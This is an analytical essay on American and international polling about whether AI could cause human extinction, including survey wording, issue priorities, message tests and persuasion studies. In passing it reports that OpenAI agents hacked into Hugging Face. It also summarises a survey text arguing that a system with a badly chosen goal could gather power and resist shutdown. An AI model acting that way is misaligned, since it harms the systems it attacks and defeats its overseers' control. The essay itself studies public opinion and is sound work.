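The order of YouGov's questions gives better evidence that people were improvising their answers. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the human race ending, and 43 per cent were concerned. Later in the survey, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. So at least 23 per cent were concerned about one way humanity could end, though they had not said they were concerned about it ending in general. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people treat a specific event as more probable than a broader one that includes it. A more charitable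 explanation is that they hadn't thought about the end of humanity until they were asked about nuclear weapons. Under either explanation, they were working out their answers during the survey.

For AI the gap was much smaller, 46 per cent against 43. In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and 41 per cent were concerned. Perhaps people thought of AI anyway, or both questions measured the same general unease.

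Other changes to the wording made little difference. Critics had complained that YouGov's first poll primed people by asking about AI overtaking human intelligence and mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. In the second poll, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one mentioning "profound risks" to the end. It also asked how likely extinction was, with "impossible" as an option, before asking how concerned people were. One person in ten chose "impossible", and 46 per cent were again concerned.

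YouGov also ran a proper experiment on a related question, whether to support a six-month pause on some AI development. It gave people one of three versions at random:

- With no arguments, 57 per cent supported a pause.
- With the argument of the technology leaders who wanted one, 61 per cent did.
- With that argument and the critics' reply, 60 per cent did.

If people had no leaning at all, a one-sided argument should have moved them by more than four points.

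However, poll totals can stay steady even if individuals change their answers. Only interviewing the same people again could show whether they do, and no pollster appears to have published such interviews on AI and extinction.

The "don't know" shares are modest. About 15 per cent gave no view in Politico's poll, 14 per cent gave none when YouGov asked about "a technology", and about 21 per cent took no side on the plain version of the pause question. In Quinnipiac's polling, only 2 per cent didn't say how concerned they were about human survival, but 12 per cent didn't say whether they feared people or autonomous agents more. The second question is harder because it takes some idea of how AI might do harm, while almost anyone can say how concerned they are.

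Americans seem to have a real preference for caution about AI, though they improvise when asked how likely extinction is. In 2023 they favoured caution under several question wordings, but their estimates of the likelihood of extinction depended on the response scale they were given. By October 2026 they also seemed to distinguish extinction from AI's other dangers. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent a high risk to many jobs, compared with 33 per cent for extinction. If people had merely been venting about AI, their answers to all three questions would have been more similar.

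### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Polls by different organisations don't show whether fear has risen or fallen, because each asked a different question. Fear seems to climb steadily if YouGov's 46 per cent from 2023 is compared with Yahoo's 53, Politico's 63 and Quinnipiac's 73, but it seems to have fallen sharply by June 2026 if the comparison is with The Argument's 27 per cent.

According to YouGov (2025), the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent that June, compared with 46 per cent when YouGov asked the same question in 2023. The fall between 2023 and March 2025 is probably too large to be chance, and it fits the way the risk dropped out of the news after the CAIS statement. The 6-point rise from March to June is less certain. The June figure has a margin of error of 4 points, and if the March sample was about as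 large, the difference between the two has a margin of nearly 6.

By the middle of 2025, prompted concern was back to roughly its level of two years earlier. But the share of Americans who named AI without prompting doubled between April 2023 and December 2025. The simplest explanation is that many of the people who newly thought of AI would already have said they were concerned in 2023 if a pollster had asked.

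YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the figure for conservatives was almost unchanged at 44 per cent. Unless concern fell sharply among moderates, the national figure also rose.

In September, 53 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from its March poll. The new worry seems to have been about long-term danger rather than the AI people encounter at work or on their phones.

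### Other countries

Politico's poll covered 12,407 adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the results, more than half the adults in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the United States, Canada, Britain and France, the share was close to two-thirds. These shares include people who answered "moderate" and would be smaller without them, as the American share is.

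Not every report of the poll is reliable. 72news.ru reports that 50.8 per cent of respondents in Britain and 47.7 per cent in the United States see such risks, but those figures match the shares who wanted to pause AI development (51 and 48 per cent).

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico that the results fit the classic pattern of a technology panic, with few bad effects today but much fear of the future. He noted that at least a third of respondents in every country except Spain rarely or never used AI, and predicted that people would fear it less as they gained experience with it.

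American data only partly support him. In June 2025, 51 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, compared with 26 per cent of all Americans. But in 2023, 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them. Younger people probably use AI more, and they also worry more, so using AI may not cause the worry, but nothing in these figures suggests that it reduces it.

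Britain has a longer series of polls using the same wording. In 2016, YouGov first asked Britons to name the three most likely causes of human extinction, and only 5 per cent chose "robots/artificial intelligence". YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* (2023) reports that the share rose by 10 points in 2023, after ChatGPT and the CAIS statement. In September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported another rise in general worry, which coincided with that month's warnings.

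In a Russian poll of 1,800 adults, about 59 per cent said fears of AI escaping human control were justified and 31 per cent said they were exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). (The newspaper dates the poll to November 2026, which must be a misprint because that month had not yet begun.) Older Russians were more likely to call the fears justified, at 68 per cent of those over 60 compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. In the United States in 2023, younger people were the more worried. The difference may reflect the question as much as the country, because a young Russian could think the fear exaggerated and still feel some of it.

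## Why does a widespread worry rank so low among people's priorities?

Most people who tell pollsters that AI is likely to wipe out humanity don't count AI among the issues that matter most to them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports the clearest evidence, The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two top issues. A quarter thought extinction likely and did not list AI. The rest follows by subtraction:

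| | AI among top two issues | AI not among top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7 per cent of voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction (2 out of 27) ranked AI among their top two issues, compared with about 5 per cent of other voters (4 out of 73). Expecting extinction therefore hardly raised AI's priority. Because of rounding, the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 11 per cent in the first group and from about 3.4 to 7.5 per cent in the second. Even at 11 per cent, nearly nine in ten voters who expected extinction ranked two other issues above AI.

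About two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI high didn't think extinction was likely, so they were presumably worried about job losses or some other harm.

### What could explain the gap

Researchers and commentators have offered several explanations, and each predicts something that the poll itself didn't measure.

| Explanation | What else should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| The answer about extinction is a non-attitude | Many people would answer differently in a second interview |
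| The danger feels remote | AI's priority would jump once it harmed people in their own lives |
| People feel powerless | They would act if someone gave them a way to |
| Other problems are more pressing | AI would do much better when people rate each issue separately than when they have to choose |
| People avoid thinking about death | Any message about mass death would put them off |
| People misjudge exponential growth | They would expect the danger to arrive much later than experts do |

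Several of these explanations could be true of the same person. A man who is behind on his rent may also believe that nothing he does will affect what AI companies build.

### Did people mean it?

The Argument interviewed each voter only once, so no one can check whether the 27 per cent would repeat their answer. Still, the figures limit how much non-attitudes can explain.

Suppose some of the 27 per cent sincerely expected extinction and the rest made up their answer on the spot. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the sincere people ranked AI in their top two, but only about 5 per cent of the rest did, the same rate as among other voters. For the whole group to average 7 per cent, only about one person in eighteen could have been sincere, or 1.5 per cent of all voters.

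It is hard to believe that only one or two voters in a hundred really expected this outcome. By late August, about a third of the people in the Existential Risk Observatory's survey named AI without a prompt when asked what could end humanity, although the survey used an opt-in panel and naming a possible cause is a weaker claim than calling it likely. If more voters did expect the outcome, then most sincere believers also ranked other issues higher. Non-attitudes probably account for some of the 27 per cent, but they don't explain the sincere believers' priorities.

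### Which messages would make people act

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talking about extinction is the wrong way to rouse the public. They surveyed 1,063 Americans through five online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

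Each person saw four of the messages at a time, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Everyone did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. The aim was to find out which messages would be most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

Survey researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. In the simplest version, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, with the result divided by the number of times it appeared. If people chose at random, they would pick each message as best a quarter of the time and as worst equally often, so it would score zero. The method suits a question about priorities because it makes people choose among dangers they might all call "very important" on an ordinary scale.

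Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst, and those on existential risk scored lowest.

Existential risk ranked last or second to last out of six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. These detailed results are less uniform than the claim in the paper's abstract that existential risk came last "across all demographics".

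A message can also come last and still move people. A woman might be willing to sign a petition about any of the six themes, but find jobs the most compelling and extinction the least. Her answers would lower extinction's score whenever she saw it, even though she would sign a petition about it. The test measured only how compelling people found the themes relative to one another, not whether they went on to sign anything.

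Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better or worse writing could have changed the result for extinction too, although Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme mattered more than the style of the message.

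Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI's risks. Their co-authors came from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four wanted more public pressure for safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which they hoped would also reduce the risk of AI catastrophe. They counted themselves among those already alarmed about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to play it down. But Seismic had already picked out jobs and relationships as promising themes from a five-country survey that June, so the message test checked a strategy that its designers already favoured.

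They ran it nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and eleven months before the warnings of September 2026. Nobody appears to have repeated it. A message about losing control of AI would probably seem less abstract now, but fears about jobs have grown as well. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points in a year. Messages about extinction could therefore have gained appeal since 2025 and still appeal less than messages about jobs.

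### Death, doubling and distance

Trippenbach and colleagues offered three psychological reasons why people don't respond to talk of extinction. They acknowledged that all three came from research on other subjects and that they had no direct experiments on AI.

One possible explanation is the fear of death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and dismissing the message. If so, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention but also make them reject the argument.

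The paper's results fit this theory badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death, but they did better than messages about extinction. In focus groups on AI and children, people repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers whose suicides had been linked to chatbots in the news. Searches for "AI suicide" also rose far above searches for "AI extinction". A defender of the theory could reply that a stranger's death doesn't remind people of their own, but that wouldn't explain why the messages about weapons did better than those about extinction.

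The paper's second reason was that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows 512-fold in three years. Someone who expects it to keep adding the amount it added in the first four months would predict only tenfold growth. They might find a forecast of rapid AI progress absurd, even after seeing several years of accurate data.

This could explain why many people think the danger is unlikely. It is a weaker explanation for the quarter of voters who called extinction likely but still cared more about other issues, unless they believed extinction was far off. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people who expect extinction when they expect it.

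The last reason was distance from people's own lives. People pay more attention to information they can connect with themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues addressed a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy though no full nuclear war had happened. They replied that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people then alive remembered burning cities from the Second World War.

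That is a fair answer, but it also means that people can respond to the threat of extinction once they have something to picture, so the obstacle may be temporary.

Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, a colleague at The Argument, also thought that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Voters in their poll opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI was already most common. Jain compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the court overturned the ruling in 2022.

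Opinion on jobs shows a similar gap between what people expect for the country and what they fear for themselves. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Yet in the Gallup poll that Saad reported, only 27 per cent of workers worried about their own jobs. The two questions covered different people and periods, so the gap is inexact, but it is large. If most people can expect AI to destroy jobs without fearing for their own, they can probably believe AI could cause extinction without feeling threatened by it.

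### What people put ahead of it

Voters had many other worries in the autumn of 2026. KSAT's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of registered voters taken less than four weeks before the midterm elections. About eight in ten named the economy or the cost of living among their top issues, and about two-thirds named healthcare and the war in Iran.

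Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) lets us compare AI directly with other issues, because Pew asked voters about 16 of them separately. These are some of the results:

| Issue | Very important to their vote |
|---|---|
| The economy | 84% |
| The future of democracy | 73% |
| Healthcare | 68% |
| Abortion | 46% |
| Gun policy | 45% |
| Artificial intelligence | 44% |
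| Environment and climate policy | 41% |

AI came eleventh, only just behind abortion and guns, which have featured in American campaigns for decades. When people could rate every issue, 44 per cent called AI very important, but when The Argument asked for their top two issues, only 6 per cent included it. You would expect this gap if many people considered AI important but thought other problems mattered more.

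But voters readily call issues "very important". The percentages for all 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter gave about eight of them that rating. AI's 44 per cent was a little below the average of 51. Pew also asked about AI in general, so a voter worried about chatbots in schools would have given the same answer as one worried about human survival.

People can express fear just as easily. In April 2026 Chapman University asked 1,221 Americans about their fears and, for the first time, included specific questions on AI. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, 51.9 per cent were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, which made it the third most common fear. Respondents did not have to choose between that fear and the fear of a loved one falling seriously ill, which 51.8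 per cent reported.

Petrol prices show how quickly people's concerns can change. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that 74 per cent of adults were very concerned about the price of petrol and energy, up from 43 per cent in January, before the conflict with Iran. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. People see the price of petrol every time they fill up. On Jain's account, concern about AI would jump in a similar way if AI began to cost people money or hurt someone they knew.

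Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction can still rationally worry more about petrol prices if she thinks extinction is decades away, or that her vote might bring down prices but won't stop AI.

Asking people to choose their top issue from a list can also hide some of their concern about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people saw AI as one of several changes making life less stable, rather than as a separate problem. Someone who fears losing their job to AI may therefore name the economy as their top issue. This can't hide much worry about extinction, though, because hardly anyone would classify extinction as an economic or healthcare issue.

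### Nothing to be done?

Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *Terminator*, also told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don't have anything I can do to control [AI]." Several people who replied to Addy in 2022 had seen acquaintances drop the subject because they, too, felt they couldn't do anything about it.

The AP-NORC poll for which Theusch spoke suggests why voting, too, may not seem like a way to help. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but few thought one party would handle AI better than the other. A voter who takes the danger seriously but sees no difference between the candidates on AI has good reason to choose based on other issues.

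If powerlessness holds people back, they should act when offered a direct choice. The November 2026 elections came close to testing this, because voters in many places could decide on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped companies build them.

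That doesn't show that AI had become a priority. Someone who came to vote because of the cost of living can tick one more box with no extra effort. Most of the complaints about data centres would also apply to any large factory that uses a lot of water. Local critics said the buildings were noisy, lowered property values, used too much energy and water, and raised utility bills, according to PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

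Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), by academics who surveyed 1,000 adults that August, reports people's reasons, in their own words, for opposing data centers. Respondents most often mentioned harm to the environment (28 per cent), followed by quality of life (15 per cent). Another 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, and 10 per cent mentioned utility costs. Even that distrust could mean anything from a dislike of chatbots to a fear of extinction.

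### How much AI counted in the midterms

In CNN's voter poll at the November 2026 midterms, 23 per cent of voters called AI and data centres crucial to their vote, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) similarly reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. This is weak confirmation, because the two networks probably used the same interviews. The year before, CBS News (2025) described a single voter poll that the research company SSRS ran for CBS, CNN and four other news organisations.

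We can learn little from CNN's figures about how much AI catastrophe mattered to voters, because the question combined AI with data centres. A farmer worried about his well and a programmer worried about human survival could both call "AI and data centres" crucial. Views on the two issues are related. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. But a dislike of AI could make people oppose data centres, a noisy data centre nearby could turn them against AI, or both views could come from an older distrust of technology companies.

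The Republican polling firm Cygnal got a very different result. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in a webinar that Mills reported on that AI was "literally the bottom option", named by 1 per cent of voters as what had driven their vote. The four polls agree better than they seem to, once you look at what each asked people to do:

| Poll | What voters had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | List their two top issues | 6% |
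| Pew, October 2026 | Rate the importance of each of 16 issues | 44% very important |
| CNN, November 2026 | Say how much AI and data centres affected their vote | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| Cygnal, November 2026 | Say what drove their vote | 1% |

AI got 1 and 6 per cent in the polls that made people choose between issues, and much more in those that let people rate it separately. The Cygnal and CNN polls were taken after the hacking of Hugging Face and the September warnings, so those events hadn't made AI a deciding issue for many voters. The hacking had harmed companies rather than voters, so Jain's prediction about what would happen if voters were harmed remains untested.

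But Buchanan's respondents did care about AI. When he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

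## What happens when people hear the case for the first time?

Most of the voters in those polls had probably never heard the full case that AI could cause a catastrophe. Several researchers and campaigners have presented it to people and recorded their reactions. When they compared each person's answers before and after, most people's hadn't changed. Those who did change their answers mostly became more concerned, unless they had also read counter-arguments.

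Five studies measured the effect of a warning directly. The Existential Risk Observatory published the first in 2023, using the same experiment that produced its 7 per cent figure for unprompted awareness. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 survey by a small research group. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a 2025 pilot study, which he ran because he wanted to build a mass movement for AI safety. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested newspaper-style headlines in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

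| Study | People | What they read or heard | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 500 Americans and Dutch people | One article or video | None |
| AI Impacts | About 500 Americans in the main round | One of eleven short arguments | People who read an argument about AI and music |
| Wilson | 100 Americans | One of four short texts | None |
| Hoes and Gilardi | More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain | Headlines about catastrophe | People who saw headlines about present harms or benefits |
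| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a public event | About an hour of talk and questions | None |

### How many people changed their answers

After reading an article or watching a video, the Existential Risk Observatory's participants raised their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. About 40 per cent of them added AI to their list of three events that could end humanity, or moved it up the list. That share ranged from 26 per cent for the least effective article or video to 64 per cent for the most effective.

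The other 60 per cent did neither. Only about 7 per cent of participants had named AI beforehand, so at least half of all participants left it off their lists minutes after reading or watching a warning that it could wipe out humanity. They may have disbelieved the warning, or believed it and still thought three other dangers more likely. Either way, not all participants were giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

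Wilson's results look much more dramatic. His participants spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey, including reading one of these texts:

- a report that many experts are worried
- an explanation of why a system with a badly chosen goal might gather power and resist being switched off
- a comparison of humanity to an eight-year-old who owns a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it
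- a story in which people gradually lose control of AI

Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Far fewer did in the other two studies that reported the direction in which each person's views changed.

| Study | More concerned, or gave a higher probability | No change | Less concerned, or gave a lower probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, main round | 20% | 65% | 15% |
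| Kestin and Soares | 33% | 61% | 7% |
| Wilson | 79% | 19% | 2% |

The difference comes largely from the questions. AI Impacts and Kestin and Soares asked people for a probability before and after, then calculated the change. Wilson asked only after the reading whether it had affected people's concern, and offered three degrees of "more concerned" but one of "less concerned". Of those who answered, 27 per cent ticked "slightly more concerned", which someone who has just read a worrying text can easily do out of politeness. Without them, the share who said they were more concerned falls to 52 per cent.

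Twenty of Wilson's 100 participants were friends and family, whom he thanked for putting up with months of talk about AI risk, so they had almost certainly heard the case before. The other 80 came from Prolific, the website that the Existential Risk Observatory also used.

His question may still have captured something the others didn't, because people can become more worried about an event without thinking it more likely. For example, a driver who passes a bad accident may become more nervous without thinking she is more likely to crash.

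Of Wilson's four texts, the story about gradually losing control did best and the explanation of badly chosen goals did worst. With only about 25 readers for each text, the differences could easily be due to chance. If all four texts were equally effective, differences at least this large would still occur about 18 per cent of the time.

### Would any text have had the same effect?

A person's answer can change just from being asked the same question twice. To measure this effect, AI Impacts gave some participants a fake argument. It introduced the text, like the ten real arguments, as a case that AI might threaten humanity, but the text claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

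Participants rated the music argument the third most compelling of the eleven, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates of the danger, ahead of only two of the real arguments. People's ratings of how compelling an argument was are therefore very weak evidence of whether they followed it.

The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of about 24 per cent. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because if everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 20 per cent to 15 per cent would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

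AI Impacts called its work small and scrappy, and some of the answers were baffling, as you would expect from non-attitudes. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate of the danger from 26 per cent to zero. People also changed their answers more, both up and down, when they used a slider, since it's hard to hit the same number twice.

Arguments about human affairs getting out of hand, for example because people build catastrophic tools or events move too fast, raised risk estimates more than arguments about AI systems as a rival species or as agents with bad goals. Similarly, in a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, more respondents worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

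Hoes and Gilardi's three online experiments had far more participants and a better comparison. Some people saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about discrimination and misinformation or about AI's benefits. According to SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), the headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it, but participants remained much more worried about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi wanted to know whether talk of doomsday distracts people from those problems, and found that it doesn't.

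These experiments are the best evidence that a warning by itself can increase fear of AI catastrophe. But a headline gives people a claim without the reasons for it, so the experiments can't show what happens when newcomers follow the argument step by step. The ranking of people's worries is also consistent with the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which extinction was the least compelling theme.

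### An evening at Harvard

The audience at the Harvard event on 11 March 2026 heard the fullest version of the case. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares matched 89 people's answers from before the event with their answers from after it.

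Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by choosing one of seven ranges. The median answer was 40 to 60 per cent beforehand and 60 to 80 per cent afterwards, which Kestin and Soares reported as the midpoints, 50 and 70 per cent. The median can only jump from one range to the next, so it rose much more than the average, which went from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

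Agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 93 to 96 per cent. The share who *strongly* agreed rose more, from 73 to 85 per cent.

These percentages can't be generalised to the public, because the audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before he spoke, their median estimate was 50 per cent, compared with the 15 per cent that Elsey and Moss estimated for American adults in 2023. The questions differed, and Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised the estimates. But the audience wasn't typical even of Harvard, since only about 40 per cent of its undergraduates agreed with the CAIS statement in a 2024 survey.

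An audience like this is especially likely to leave out people who would argue, because anyone who thinks the idea is nonsense can choose not to come. Of those who came, 93 per cent already agreed that the risk should be a priority. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk hadn't convinced them, the results for the remaining 89 exaggerate its effect. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two researchers who reported the results.

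The more useful results compare people by how much they had heard about the argument before that day.

| Had heard or read | People | Estimate rose | No change | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

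People with little prior knowledge started with about the same estimates as everyone else, so the differences between the groups emerged during the event. You would expect this if the case for AI catastrophe were new to some of the audience and familiar to the rest. People who already knew the argument had already decided how much weight to give it.

Another explanation is that people who know little about a subject may agree with whoever is speaking. The same 15 people might have lowered their estimates after an hour with a persuasive sceptic. Everyone at the event heard the same speaker, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

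The results for the smallest groups need particular caution. None of the 15 people who had heard only a little became less worried, but the true rate among such people could be as high as 18 per cent. At that rate, about one in twenty groups of 15 would include nobody who became less worried. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers. Kestin and Soares suggested that experts may have been better able to judge the objections that came up, but acknowledged that the evidence for any downward trend was weak.

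Only one of the 89 people in the study at Harvard had heard nothing at all about the argument before. That person's estimate must have gone up, because 29 people raised theirs and the groups in the table account for 28 of them.

### Whose warning do people believe?

AI Impacts found that the argument from expert opinion was the worst of eleven at raising people's estimates. But Wilson's text about worried experts was the second most effective of his four at increasing concern.

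A reader of the AI Impacts survey suggested a reason for its result. Participants had initially put the chance of extinction at 24 per cent on average, and the argument mentioned experts who put it at around 5 per cent. That lower figure might well have reassured them. Wilson's text also contained a 5 per cent figure, but he never asked his readers for a probability, so they gave no estimate that the figure could lower.

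*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which the research firm Engagious tested warnings from the heads of AI companies. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

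In the first round, on 28 and 29 July 2026, the script's reason for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious didn't explain the difference.

Yet participants supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The message Engagious recommended included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. People can want to be able to shut down a powerful AI system without believing it might kill everyone, so support for such rules is poor evidence that someone accepts the case for AI catastrophe.

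In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the company heads with the story of the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and concluded that a real example had made the future danger believable.

That conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, and any of those changes could have helped. It dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, argued instead that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction.

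Engagious didn't name a client or give the number of participants in its summary. The scripts were meant to build support for safety rules, so the client was probably an organisation that wants such rules.

When these participants objected, they often objected to the remedy, and people who argue over how to control AI have usually accepted that it needs controlling. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and accepted regulation grudgingly, and some conservative men feared that nothing would constrain China. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

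Engagious' script ended with a list of policies that a government could adopt, which may also have kept people from feeling powerless and dismissing the danger as a result. Kendall-Taylor (2026), in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, argues that it matters whether people hear AI described as inevitable or manageable.

### What lawmakers told a campaigner

The remaining evidence comes from advocates who described their own conversations. They chose whom to talk to and which stories to tell, so their accounts are anecdotal.

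The most detailed account is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez. She worked for ControlAI, a campaign group, and between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 she briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

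Politicians are usually too polite to call a briefing stupid, so García Martínez counted what they did rather than what they said. ControlAI asked them to support a public statement that acknowledged concern about AI as an extinction risk and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. When the group first showed the wording to several MPs and staff members, they said nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met signed it.

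That is a high rate for a request that sounded hopeless, though these lawmakers had agreed to a meeting and many others had not. The reasons the other two-thirds didn't sign are less clear. Some may have disagreed, while others may have wanted more time or had a rule against signing campaign statements.

She also opened differently from Soares, by showing lawmakers the CAIS statement and the list of people who had signed it rather than by claiming that AI could wipe out humanity. They were sometimes surprised to recognise a name, and she then explained why the signatories were worried. Some lawmakers suspected that the company heads on the list were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investment.

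Another told her that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. García Martínez treated replies like this as hidden assumptions that a few gentle questions could clear away. A sceptic might count the same reply as a reasoned objection. Wilson likewise concluded that his friends and family were sceptical because they didn't understand the risks, rather than because they disagreed about them. Advocates who attribute objections to misunderstanding will report very little controversy, however many objections they hear.

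After more than 140 ControlAI briefings, García Martínez wrote that a lawmaker's party had affected the meetings less than personal background, such as experience in computer science or a child who worked in technology. By July 2026, more than 125 British lawmakers supported ControlAI's campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, according to Fortune (2026).

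### Does an embarrassed speaker make the idea seem fringe?

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares, who leads the institute, argued that people who warn about AI often create the resistance they fear, because listeners take their cue from the speaker. He thought listeners would treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seemed ashamed of it, but would be more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presented it as a serious threat that Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies also worry about.

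He described a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI systems might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence would wipe people "completely off the map", and thought this could start in as little as three years.

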